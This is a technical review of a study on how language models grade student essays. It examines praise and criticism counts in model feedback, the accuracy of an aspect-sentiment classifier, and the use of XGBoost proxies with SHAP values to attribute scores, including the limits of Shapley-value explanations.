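| 4. Coherence devices mostly absent | coherence device | Organization | Criticism |
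| 5. Limited language control, awkward phrasing, poor word choice | language, phrasing, word choice | Language | Criticism |
| 6. Basic vocabulary; mistakes in grammar and punctuation | vocabulary, grammar, punctuation | Language | Criticism |

Counting each sentence once per trait gives no praise, one criticism of content, two of organization and two of language. The majority vote is negative for all three traits, which fits the low score.

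But it is not clear that each sentence should count once. Mathew and colleagues describe sentence-level mentions, but the classifier labels each listed word. Counting by word gives content four criticisms, organization three and language six. Organization also gets four if "coherence", which is also listed separately, counts again inside "coherence devices". GPT-4 gave content and organization the same score. Organization looks twice as bad as content when counted by sentence, but the same or slightly better when counted by word.

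The classifier may also disagree with the human reading. In the second sentence, "strong" appears close to "reasons", and only the verb "lacks" shows that the reasons are missing. Anyone who knows what coherence devices are for will see that the fourth sentence is a criticism, but the classifier's confidence might be below 90%, in which case the sentence isn't counted.

The first sentence is the most troublesome. It is the only praise in the feedback, but the count misses it because it contains no listed word. The models often give weak essays credit for addressing the question, so this sentence may well be why GPT-4 scored the essay 2.5 points higher than the instructor did.

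Researchers call the target of such an opinion an implicit aspect, because no word in the sentence names it. *From Annotation to Adaptation* (2025) reports that 35% of the aspects in a new set of sports feedback are implicit, compared with none in the standard laptop and restaurant reviews. Essay feedback is probably closer to sports feedback than to laptop reviews, since both tell learners how they performed. If so, a method that starts by matching words will miss many of the aspects in essay feedback.

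### Praise and criticism across the scores

Despite these problems, the share of DREsS essays with a negative verdict clearly falls as the score rises, often to nearly zero at the top. The share with a positive verdict rises, often to above 80% for high-scoring essays. This holds for all three traits and for both the GPT and the Llama models.

On ASAP Task 1, the persuasive letter, the pattern is clear for content, organization and awareness of audience. For word choice, sentence fluency and conventions, praise and criticism rise and fall irregularly from one score to the next.

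Part of this difference may come from how the researchers grouped the essays. The DREsS charts run from 1 to 5, the range of a single trait score, so they appear to compare comments on language with the language score. But a Task 1 letter can deserve a holistic 5 and still have poor spelling, which an accurate grader would criticize. An irregular pattern for conventions is therefore not necessarily a fault in the grader.

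The rubric's wording could also explain the trend. At nearly every level, the Task 1 rubric describes the details, organization and awareness of audience, in more favorable terms as the score rises. Organization, for example, goes from "little or no evidence" at level 2 to "satisfactory" at level 4 and "strong" at level 6. A model that chose a 4 from a vague impression and then restated the level 4 description would produce the trend in the charts. The trend doesn't hold for word choice and conventions, for which the rubric has no similar set of graded descriptions.

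Restating the rubric can't fully explain the trend, though. The trend is clearest on DREsS, where the rubric describes only excellent work, so a model justifying a low score has no matching description to copy.

Human teachers show a similar trend. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, sorted university writing instructors' comments by focus. In the composition course, where all the comments came from one instructor, 42% of comments on essays graded at or above the median were pure praise, compared with 27% on essays graded below it.

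### Praise and criticism across the traits

Mathew and colleagues also pooled the mentions from each model and calculated each trait's share. On Task 7, the story about patience, about 60% of GPT-4's praise concerns ideas, while about 50% of Llama 2's praise concerns style. No model gives more than 10% of its praise to conventions. Criticism is spread more evenly across traits, with organization and conventions getting a substantial share. On Task 1, most praise is about organization and content, and criticism again covers more traits.

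The researchers conclude that praise is concentrated on a few traits while criticism is spread more evenly. This describes the two ASAP tasks better than DREsS, where praise is mainly about content and criticism mainly about language.

These shares don't establish how much weight the models give each trait, so they don't show that GPT-4 mostly rewards ideas. A grader may mention a trait often because it is easy to comment on. Spelling mistakes, for instance, give a grader something specific to point out, while correct spelling rarely calls for a compliment. That alone would make conventions common in criticism and rare in praise, whatever their effect on the score. Mathew and colleagues recognize that how often a trait is mentioned doesn't measure its influence on the score, which is why they go on to the proxy model.

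### How the count goes wrong

The shares also depend on the word lists, and some listed words are very broad. The ideas list for Task 7 includes "story". Since the task is to write a story, a model may use that word for the whole essay, and "the story is a pleasure to read" then counts as praise for ideas. A model that habitually writes "the story" will therefore be counted as praising ideas more often than one that writes "the essay", even if both judge ideas identically. The style list has the same weakness because it includes "language", "sentence" and "clarity".

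Praise for one trait can also contain words listed under another. GPT-3.5's feedback on the puppy story includes a sentence explicitly about style, which credits the writer with "some command of language with descriptive details and varied sentence structure". But "details" is on the ideas list and "structure" is on the organization list. Unless the program matches the longer phrase "sentence structure" first, this one compliment on style counts as praise for three traits.

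A similar overlap may explain some of the irregular results on Task 1. The rubric mentions "transitional language", and models that follow it will use the phrase in their feedback. The phrase is on the list for transitions, but "language" by itself is on the list for word choice. Comments on transitions can therefore be counted as word choice, which the rubric doesn't cover. Mathew and colleagues found that the models differ from each other more on Task 1 than on the other sets, and they suggest that this is because its rubric doesn't define the traits they searched for. Stray matches would add to the differences.

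Sentences that name two traits are harder for the classifier. For example, the same GPT-3.5 feedback ends with the comment that the essay conveys its theme effectively, with room for improvement in organization and language. The classifier should count one criticism of organization and one of language, but the sentence opens with praise for how the essay conveys its theme.

Polite criticism can also be miscounted. The same feedback suggests that the organization "could be improved for better flow and coherence". A teacher would recognize this as criticism, but the words "improved" and "better" are positive. If the classifier labels the sentence neutral, the criticism isn't counted, and if it labels the sentence positive, the criticism is counted as praise. A stronger example is GPT-5's comment on the garbled iPod essay, which ends with a list of advice, such as adding specific details and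 clear transitions, both of which the essay lacked.

How to count mixed comments is partly a matter of definition, and the choice can change the result drastically. Almousa and colleagues count a comment that begins with encouragement but also raises an issue as a comment on the issue. Six language models wrote feedback on paragraphs from the same courses. On first drafts in the composition course, at most 0.2% of any model's comments counted as praise, compared with 27% of the instructor's. These models were not justifying a score, so the comparison with the Mathew study is loose. Still, if a model attaches a suggestion to every compliment, counting by sentence will show frequent praise, while counting by whole comment will show almost none.

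Longer feedback also contains more mentions. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. A language model listed every writing problem that a comment stated or implied, which would also catch criticism that a word list would miss. When GPT-4o assessed all nine criteria in one reply, its comments averaged 65 words and named 2.1 problems each. With a separate request for each criterion, they averaged 381 words and 6.1 problems. The reviews were the same in both cases, so their quality cannot explain the threefold rise.

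The problem counts still measured more than comment length. In the single-reply condition, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the number of problems and only −0.11 with the length of the comment. With separate requests, the correlations were −0.51 and −0.34, so the effects of criticism and length were harder to separate. In the Mathew study, the majority votes mostly remove the effect of length, but the raw counts do not. Dividing the raw counts by the number of words or sentences in the feedback would be a simple improvement.

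### How accurate the classifier might be

The DeBERTa classifier's Hugging Face page lists its training data as reviews of laptops, restaurants, televisions and T-shirts, along with tweets and Yelp reviews, but no educational feedback. A high confidence threshold only partly makes up for this gap, because a classifier can assign high confidence to wrong labels on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

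*Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (Exline, Duffin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the likely accuracy. The study applied a ready-made sentiment model, trained for Twitter, to comments that computer science students wrote on each other's work. Four researchers independently labeled 400 sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and the model matched the majority label on about 70% of them. The task was hard for people too. All four researchers agreed on only 65.5% of the sentences, although at least three agreed on 97%. The model gave one label per sentence and ignored aspects, and the study kept every prediction. Mathew and colleagues' threshold should raise accuracy on the sentences it keeps, but it discards the others.

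Systems built for educational comments have done better. *The Potential of Machine Learning and NLP for Handling Students' Feedback* (2020), a short survey, cites one for online courses that scored 86% at identifying the aspect and 82% at identifying the sentiment. (These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections.)

A classifier can become much less accurate when it is applied to a new kind of text. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) trained a classifier on artificial course reviews and tested it on real student comments. Its F1 score was only about half that of a classifier trained on real comments, even though both kinds of text were about courses. They also cite a review in which only two of fifteen studies in this area had released any labeled data. None of these figures comes from LLM-written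 comments on essays, so the accuracy of the Mathew counts is unknown.

### What a hand-labeled sample would add

Classifier errors don't threaten the main finding if they affect the same percentage of praise and criticism at every score, because such errors flatten the trend but cannot create it. Suppose the classifier mislabels 15% of each. If the true share of praise rises from 20% for weak essays to 80% for strong ones, the measured share rises from 29% to 71%.

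Errors that depend on the score are more serious. Feedback on good essays probably contains more gentle suggestions and fewer blunt verdicts than feedback on bad ones. If the classifier counts suggestions as praise, it will overstate praise mostly for high-scoring essays and make the trend look steeper than it is. The trait shares are even less reliable, because matching on a broad word assigns mentions to the wrong trait every time the word occurs, and more data will not average out that error.

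People could measure all of this by labeling a sample of the feedback by hand. Almousa and colleagues provide a careful example. Two of them labeled 50 comments at a time and revised their definitions after each round, reaching a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77 in the fourth round. Three people then labeled 100 comments, with pairwise kappas of 0.68 to 0.72. The language model that the team chose to label the remaining comments agreed with the human majority about as well as the people agreed with each other. The team then used 400 labeled comments to test whether the model's labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. That test matters most here because a classifier can label most comments correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about which trait a grader praises most.

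For the Mathew study, the sample would have to include sentences without any listed word, because otherwise it would contain no missed praise like the opening sentence on essay 2108. It would also need sentences from low-, middle- and high-scoring essays. If the classifier were right on 70% of 400 randomly chosen sentences, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Dividing the same sample among six models would leave fewer than 70 sentences for each and a margin of about 11 points, which is too wide to tell whether the classifier is equally accurate on GPT-4's and Llama 2's feedback.

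## Attributing the score to praise and criticism with SHAP

To estimate how much each kind of mention matters for the score, Mathew and colleagues trained a much simpler model to predict the grader's score from the counts. They used SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, to attribute part of each prediction to each count.

### The proxy model

The simpler model is a proxy for GPT-4, which is hard to analyze directly because it has a vast number of parameters and OpenAI doesn't publish them. The proxy for Task 7, the story about patience, has only eight inputs: the numbers of praise and criticism mentions for each of the four traits. Researchers can calculate exactly how its predictions depend on these inputs.

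The counts tend to rise and fall together. Feedback on a weak story, for example, often criticizes its ideas, organization and style. Comparing each count with the score separately would be easier, but each kind of criticism would then look important even if only one were related to the score. The proxy uses all the counts together, so it has some chance of separating those that are related to the score from those that aren't.

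For essay 2108, the DREsS essay about exercise, the input is the six counts from GPT-4's feedback: zero for each kind of praise, one for criticism of content, and two each for criticism of organization and language. The target is GPT-4's own score of 5.5. The input and target don't include the instructor's score or the text of the essay.

Mathew and colleagues trained 18 proxies, one for each combination of grader and essay set. They published SHAP results for the 12 proxies on Task 7 and DREsS, but none for Task 1, the persuasive letter.

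All the proxies are XGBoost models. XGBoost is a program for building boosted trees, and it was already a standard tool when Chen and Guestrin described it in *XGBoost* (2016). Of the 29 winning solutions that Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used it.

A regression tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts one number for each leaf. One tree might divide the stories by whether the feedback praises organization at least twice, then divide each group by whether the feedback criticizes conventions at all, producing four leaves. A single tree is crude, so boosting adds up the values from many trees. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that training adds one tree at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Each new tree is fitted to the errors that remain. If the trees so far predict 6 for a story that GPT-4 scored 8, the next tree should add some of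 the missing 2 points.

To keep the trees from memorizing the training data, XGBoost penalizes trees with many leaves or large leaf values. It can also scale down each new tree's contribution so that no single tree has too much influence.

Mathew and colleagues don't explain why they chose trees over linear regression, which would assign a fixed number of points to every mention. But trees suit the problem, because a third compliment on the ideas probably adds less information about the score than the first. A linear model can also put weight on irrelevant features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated health outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. When the relationship was even moderately curved, the linear model began to put weight on other measurements.

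### Shapley's rule

An XGBoost model can contain hundreds of trees, too many to read. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), summarizes what the trees do for one essay at a time. It takes the difference between the prediction for that essay and the average prediction, and divides it among the counts. The division follows Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part.

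The SHAP value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, which is eight for Task 7. S is any set of features that doesn't include i, possibly empty, and |S| is the number of features in it. f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature i is also known.

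The first bracket is a weight. The eight counts can be revealed one at a time in 8! = 40,320 different orders. If S contains three counts, those three come first, followed by i and then the other four, in 3! × 4! = 144 of these orders, so the weight for S is 144/40,320. The formula therefore averages the change that feature i makes over all possible orders.

With only two counts, the calculation needs just four predictions from the proxy. In an invented example, the feedback on a story praises its organization and criticizes its conventions. Given neither count, the proxy predicts 6, its average for all stories. It predicts 8 given only the praise count, 5 given only the criticism count, and 6 given both.

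| Order of revealing | Change from praise of organization | Change from criticism of conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, then criticism | 8 − 6 = +2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Criticism, then praise | 6 − 5 = +1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The two SHAP values add up to zero, the difference between the prediction of 6 and the average of 6. An average prediction can therefore result from two large contributions that cancel out.

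The order matters in this example because the two mentions interact. If their effects added up, the prediction with both known would be 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. It is 6, so the interaction lowers the prediction by one point, and Shapley's rule assigns half of that reduction to each count. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how to report the interaction separately. In the example, praise would have a main effect of +2, criticism a main effect of −1, and the interaction would be −1. Mathew and colleagues report only the combined values, so their results can't show whether, for example, criticism of conventions lowers the score more when the feedback also praises the organization.

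An unknown count is different from a count of zero. Suppose each praise mention for ideas adds one point to the prediction, whatever the other counts are, and the average feedback contains 1.2 of them. Feedback with three such mentions then has a SHAP value of 3 − 1.2 = +1.8 for this feature, and feedback with none has a value of −1.2 because it contains less praise than average.

### Why average over every order

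It may seem wasteful to go through 40,320 orders when one would also divide up the prediction completely. Lundberg and Lee's answer is a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they require three things:

- The numbers must add up to the actual prediction, when the average prediction is included as the starting point.
- A missing feature must get zero.
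- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its number must not fall.

Only Shapley's rule satisfies all three.

Other methods tend to violate the last requirement, consistency. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. A patient with both symptoms is therefore 60 points above average, and SHAP gives 30 points to each symptom. When the researchers showed this tree to 34 people recruited online, an equal split was also the most common answer.

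In a second tree, a cough adds 10 points whether or not the patient has a fever. The risk with both symptoms is 90 and the average is 25, and SHAP divides the difference between them into 30 points for fever and 35 for cough. An older method follows only the order in which the tree splits the patients, so it gives cough 40 points in the first tree and 25 in the second, although cough matters more in the second.

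Consistency matters for the essay results because they are almost entirely comparisons between features. If a method could give a feature a lower value when the feature became more influential, a ranking of praise and criticism would mean very little.

### TreeSHAP

The formula needs f(S), the expected prediction when some counts are unknown, which a program can calculate from the tree. Where the tree splits on a known count, the program follows the matching branch. Where it splits on an unknown count, the program follows both branches and weights them by the share of training essays that went each way. If 40% of those essays went to a leaf with the value 8 and 60% to a leaf with the value 5, the expected value is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2.

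Doing this separately for every set of features soon becomes impractical, since each additional feature doubles the number of sets. TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, passes through each tree once and tracks the share of sets of each size that would reach each leaf. The values for the separate trees add up to the values for the whole model. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth, rather than doubling with each feature. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

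Mathew and colleagues say that they applied SHAP but not which method they used to compute it. TreeSHAP is the usual choice for an XGBoost model, but with eight counts there are only 256 sets, so even the slow method would have worked. Both methods are exact, whereas methods that sample some of the orders add random error.

The SHAP software can run TreeSHAP under several assumptions about how the features depend on each other. One option fills in the unknown counts as if they were independent of the known ones, instead of using the shares at each branch. The choice can shift credit between counts that usually rise and fall together, and the study doesn't specify which option it used.

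### How to read the charts

SHAP produces one value per feature for every essay, so the Task 7 proxy for a single grader yields more than 12,000 values. Mathew and colleagues display them in beeswarm plots. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, each feature has a row, with one dot per essay. A dot to the right of zero means the feature raised the prediction for that essay, and a dot to the left means it lowered it. The color shows the feature's own value, here from blue for few mentions to red for many. Dots pile up where many essays have similar SHAP values.

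The red dots are mostly on the right in the rows for praise, so feedback with many compliments goes with a higher predicted score. They are mostly on the left in the rows for criticism, which goes with a lower predicted score. Mathew and colleagues report this pattern for both model families and both sets of essays.

The bar charts in the study reduce each row to one number, the mean absolute SHAP value:

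mean |SHAP| = (|φ for essay 1| + |φ for essay 2| + … + |φ for essay n|) / n

The SHAP values are in the same units as the prediction, which for Task 7 are points on the scale from 0 to 12. A value of 0.61 for praise of ideas means that this count moved the prediction up or down by 0.61 points on average. Because the formula drops the signs, a large value for criticism doesn't by itself mean lower scores. The beeswarm plot shows the direction.

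The mean also depends heavily on how common a mention is. Suppose a compliment always adds one point to the prediction, however many essays receive it. If half of the essays receive it, their SHAP value is +0.5 and that of the others is −0.5, so the mean absolute value is 0.5. If only one essay in twenty receives it, the value is +0.95 for those essays and −0.05 for the rest, and the mean absolute value is just under 0.1. The mean is the same if nineteen in twenty receive it. SHAP's documentation warns about rare features for this reason, and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead of the mean to find features that matter a lot in a few cases.

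### Results for the stories about patience

The table gives the mean absolute SHAP values for Task 7, in points on the 0–12 scale. The largest value for each grader is in bold.

| Mentions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of ideas | 0.09 | **0.61** | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Praise of organization | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | **1.17** | **0.86** |
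| Praise of style | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Praise of conventions | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Criticism of ideas | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Criticism of organization | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Criticism of style | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.32** | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Criticism of conventions | **0.29** | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

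For GPT-3.5, the four largest values are all for criticism and make up about three quarters of the column's total. This may be because GPT-3.5 scores these stories very harshly. If it seldom praises anything, the praise counts vary little between stories and help little in predicting the score.

For GPT-4, praise of ideas has the largest value, at 0.61 points, more than twice the next. For GPT-5, criticism of style (0.32) and praise of ideas (0.31) are nearly tied, and the other values are not far behind.

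Llama 3 has the most lopsided result: praise of organization moves its predicted score by 1.17 points on average, about a tenth of the whole scale, while the next feature moves it by only 0.18. Praise of organization is also the top feature for Llama 4, at 0.86 points. For Llama 2, as for GPT-3.5, the top features are criticism of organization and criticism of conventions.

These rankings often differ from what the graders mention most. About half of Llama 2's praise on this task concerns style, yet praise of style has a mean of only 0.19, well below criticism of organization. Across the models, most praise on Task 7 is about ideas and style, but praise of organization best predicts the score for Llama 3 and Llama 4. Praise is more useful for predicting scores when it appears mainly in feedback on high-scoring stories than when nearly every story receives it.

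Praise of conventions ranks last for all six graders. Correct spelling and grammar may earn few points, but the models also seldom praise conventions, which could equally explain the ranking. The means don't show which explanation is right.

Comparing the numbers within a column is also safer than comparing them across columns. SHAP divides the difference between an essay's predicted score and the average score among the features, so the values are small overall for a grader that gives nearly every essay the same score. For example, praise of ideas has about the same value for GPT-3.5 (0.09) as for Llama 3 (0.08), but it makes up a larger share of GPT-3.5's total because that total is smaller.

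### The same graders on DREsS

The English learners' essays in DREsS are scored from 3 to 15, also a 12-point range, so the values are in comparable units. The traits differ somewhat from those in Task 7. Content roughly corresponds to ideas, and language covers much of what Task 7 divides into style and conventions.

| Mentions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
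| Praise of content | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.23 | **0.20** | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Praise of organization | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.07 | **0.30** | 0.33 |
| Praise of language | 0.18 | **0.58** | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Criticism of content | **0.82** | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.23 | **0.80** |
| Criticism of organization | 0.24 | 0.26 | **0.33** | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Criticism of language | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

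The leading feature changes for five of the six graders. GPT-4's changes from praise of ideas to praise of language, with praise of content only third. Llama 4's changes from praise of organization to criticism of content. GPT-3.5's is still a criticism, but now of content, and criticism of language is tied for last. Llama 3's is still praise of organization, but its value falls from 1.17 to 0.30, just ahead of praise of language at 0.24.

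For most of these models, the pattern in the Task 7 stories about patience didn't hold for the argumentative essays, so the Task 7 table doesn't show that GPT-4's scores generally depend most on ideas, or Llama 3's on organization. The two sets differ in the writers, the kind of writing, the rubric and the word lists the researchers matched to each trait, and any of these could explain the change.

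What carries over somewhat better is the balance between praise and criticism. When the values are added up, criticism outweighs praise for GPT-3.5 on both sets, and praise outweighs criticism for GPT-4 and Llama 3 on both. For GPT-5, criticism is slightly ahead both times. Llama 4 switches from praise to criticism, and Llama 2 goes from a large lead for criticism to an even split. (These sums are only a rough guide, since adding absolute values ignores that contributions to the same essay can cancel out.)

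The bottom row is the most surprising because the graders criticize language more than anything else on DREsS, yet for five of the six, criticism of language has the lowest value or ties for it. This is probably because the essays are by learners of English, and a grader can find some fault with the language in almost every one. If so, a criticism of language does little to distinguish an essay that got 7 points from one that got 11. Criticism of content probably varies more with the score, at least for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4.

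Llama 2's values are all small, with none above 0.20. Llama 2 gives many of these essays high scores, which may leave its proxy with little variation to explain. Alternatively, the counts may be poor predictors of its scores. The bar charts would look much the same in either case.

### What Mathew and colleagues conclude

The researchers conclude from the SHAP analysis that the scores are consistent with the feedback, because praise raises the predicted score and criticism lowers it. They think this consistency makes the models useful to instructors for preliminary assessments and comments, though not as a replacement for human grading.

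Mathew and colleagues also conclude that the models stress different traits. For some, one kind of mention dominates, as praise of ideas does for GPT-4 on Task 7, while others, like GPT-5, are more balanced. They suggest that this partly explains why the models' scores differ.

Both conclusions are about the graders, but the SHAP values describe the proxies. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming that the proxy approximates the grader's scoring reasonably well and that the counts capture the signals that matter most for the score.

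## Checking how much the SHAP result can show

An analyst can calculate SHAP values for any proxy, even one that predicts GPT-4's scores badly. If the proxy predicts 6 for a story that GPT-4 scored 9, the SHAP values explain only how that 6 differs from the proxy's average prediction, not the 3-point gap between the proxy and GPT-4. The analyst should therefore first check fidelity, which is how closely the proxy reproduces the grader's scores on essays the proxy wasn't trained on.

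### Fidelity

The usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of (y − p)²) / (sum of (y − average y)²)

Here y is the grader's score for an essay and p is the proxy's prediction. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the proxy does no better than predicting the average score every time. The analyst should calculate R² on essays held out of training, because boosted trees can match their training scores closely by memorizing quirks of particular essays.

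Mathew and colleagues report no R² or other measure of fit for their 18 proxies. Their SHAP values still limit how much the proxies can explain, because a prediction can't differ from the average prediction by more than the sum of that essay's absolute SHAP values. For Llama 2 on DREsS, the published means add up to 0.70, so the proxy's predictions lie, on average, at most 0.70 points from their mean. The proxy misses most of the variation if Llama 2's own scores typically lie two points from their mean, but it may capture nearly all of it if they typically lie 0.8 points away. The researchers could easily check this, since they have those scores.

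Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, checked fidelity before interpreting any SHAP values. They studied essays from grades 6 and 8 on three writing tasks, with about 12,700 responses per task. Human raters had scored each response on two traits, Expression and Conventions. The researchers trained six DeBERTa models to predict these scores, one for each combination of task and trait. The models agreed with the human raters at a QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89, far better than the untrained graders in the Mathew study.

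They then described each response with 61 features, such as sentence length, vocabulary, transition words and punctuation problems, and tried four ways to reproduce the DeBERTa scores from those features.

| Method | Input to the proxy | R² across the six scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups from theory | Averages for six predefined groups of features | 0.33–0.57 |
| Clusters | Averages for groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
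| Factor analysis | Scores on up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 features separately | 0.81–0.95 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. It had the highest R² for all six scorers, even though its R² was measured on held-out responses and the other models' R² on the same responses they were fitted to. The groups from theory are the easiest to interpret, but an analyst who chose them for that reason would be explaining a proxy that does not account for 43% to 67% of the variation in the scores.

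Hemenway and Wolfe calculated SHAP values only for the random forests. For each task, they compared the 20 most important features for Expression with the 20 most important for Conventions, and 75% to 90% were the same. Two random sets of 20 would share about a third. The two traits differed more in how much weight the shared features had. Vocabulary measures mattered more for Expression, and clause length and readability mattered more for Conventions. The top feature for all six scorers was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighboring sentences with the number of sentences, so it partly measures length.

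The researchers also checked whether the important features match the rubric. One of them had listed in advance which features belong to each part of the rubric. Among the top 15 features, those on the list accounted for 90% to 95% of the SHAP importance for Expression, but 12% to 18% for Conventions.

The low figure for Conventions has three possible explanations, and the data can't show which is right. The scorers may mostly ignore grammar and spelling and rely on general signs of a good essay. Hemenway and Wolfe give two other possible reasons. First, the features for mechanics were crude. The grammar check, for example, covered only some patterns of subject–verb agreement, so the forest could hardly assign grammar much importance even if DeBERTa tracked it well. Second, the list of features that count as matching the rubric may be incomplete. Cohesion strength is on the list for Expression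 but not for Conventions, so the same leading feature raises one figure and lowers the other.

High fidelity would mean less in the Mathew study than in Hemenway and Wolfe's. Hemenway and Wolfe take their features from the essay, while the Mathew study counts praise and criticism in comments that the grader wrote in the same reply as the score. Comments written to justify a score should predict it well, no matter how the grader chose it.

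An analyst can also apply Shapley's rule to the scorer itself, without a proxy, by leaving out parts of the text. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) does this for models that rate teaching quality from about 6,000 segments of classroom transcripts. Deleting the sentences with high Shapley values usually changed the predicted rating more than deleting the sentences an LLM had named as its reasons. The test favors Shapley values somewhat, since they also measure what happens when sentences are missing. Still, the test checks the explanation against the actual scorer, which nobody has done for the praise and criticism counts.

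### Counts that rise and fall together

SHAP can credit the wrong feature even when the proxy has perfect fidelity. Suppose the feedback praises both organization and style in half of the stories and neither in the other half. The grader gives the praised stories 8 points and the others 4. Three proxies reproduce these scores exactly, but their SHAP values for a praised story differ.

| Proxy | Praise of organization | Praise of style |
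|---|---|---|
| 4 points, plus 4 for praise of organization | +2 | 0 |
| 4 points, plus 4 for praise of style | 0 | +2 |
| 4 points, plus 2 for each | +1 | +1 |

All three have an R² of 1, so a fidelity check can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only for a story praised for one trait and not the other, and the data contains no such stories.

The Mathew counts probably overlap a lot, partly because one compliment can count for several traits, but they aren't perfectly correlated. When XGBoost splits a tree, it picks the count that reduces the error most, so a slightly better predictor can get most of the SHAP importance even when another is nearly as good. This could explain why praise of organization dominates the chart for Llama 3 on Task 7, but the chart could look the same if Llama 3 really does rely on organization.

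The table gives marginal SHAP values, also called interventional values, which a program calculates by filling in the unknown counts without regard to the known ones. Conditional values instead use only essays that match the known counts. In the example, feedback that praises style also praises organization, so both conditional values are +1 for all three proxies.

Researchers disagree about whether conditional or marginal Shapley values are better. When a model uses only one of two correlated features, conditional values can give credit to the unused one, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as misleading. Marginal values give the unused feature no credit, but they depend on predictions for unrealistic cases, such as the example in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) of a person under 16 with a driver's license.

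Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They also show that conditional values depend on how the analyst divides up the features. In the earlier invented story, the feedback praises organization and criticizes conventions, with SHAP values of +1.5 and −1.5. If the analyst adds a count of praise for "structure" that always equals the count of praise for organization, the predictions stay the same, but each praise count now gets +0.83 and criticism of conventions goes from −1.5 to −1.67. The values change because the criticism came before the single praise count in half of the possible orders, but comes before both praise counts in only a third of them. Criticism of conventions now looks twice as important as praise of organization, although the two looked equally important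 before.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that marginal and conditional values answer different questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends marginal values for applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction, since acting on those values changed the prediction more effectively. For a biological study looking for underlying causes, conditional values found more of the true features when the model used only a few. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that correlated features cause the same difficulty for many other explanation methods.

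This is a good defense of Shapley values in general, but it doesn't help the Mathew study much. Marginal values would describe the XGBoost proxy accurately, but it may be arbitrary which of two similar counts the proxy uses. Conditional values would show which comments go with high scores, but not which of them reflect the grader's reasons.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can mislead. It proves that they can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant. "Relevant" here means that the feature belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

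For example, suppose a proxy passes every story praised for its ideas, and passes the other stories only if the feedback doesn't criticize the spelling. If the four combinations are equally common, 75% of stories pass. A story with praised ideas and criticized spelling passes because of the praise, and the criticism makes no difference. But its SHAP values are +0.375 for the praise and −0.125 for the criticism. The criticism gets a negative value because someone who knew only about the criticism would put the chance of a pass at 50% instead of 75%.

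*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up by the same critics, responds to the defense that Shapley values measure something other than relevance by arguing that no one has given them a meaning that wouldn't mislead decision-makers. This is a serious problem for a student who wants to know whether spelling affected their result. It matters less for a ranking over 1,569 stories, because spelling does decide the result for some of the other stories.

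*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the debate, suggests using marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data and discussing conditional values when features are related by construction. Mathew and colleagues' counts are related in this way whenever one compliment counts for two traits. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading SHAP values as effects, as if one more mention would change the score by a certain amount. Mathew and colleagues come close to doing this when they write that praise mentions increase the scores.

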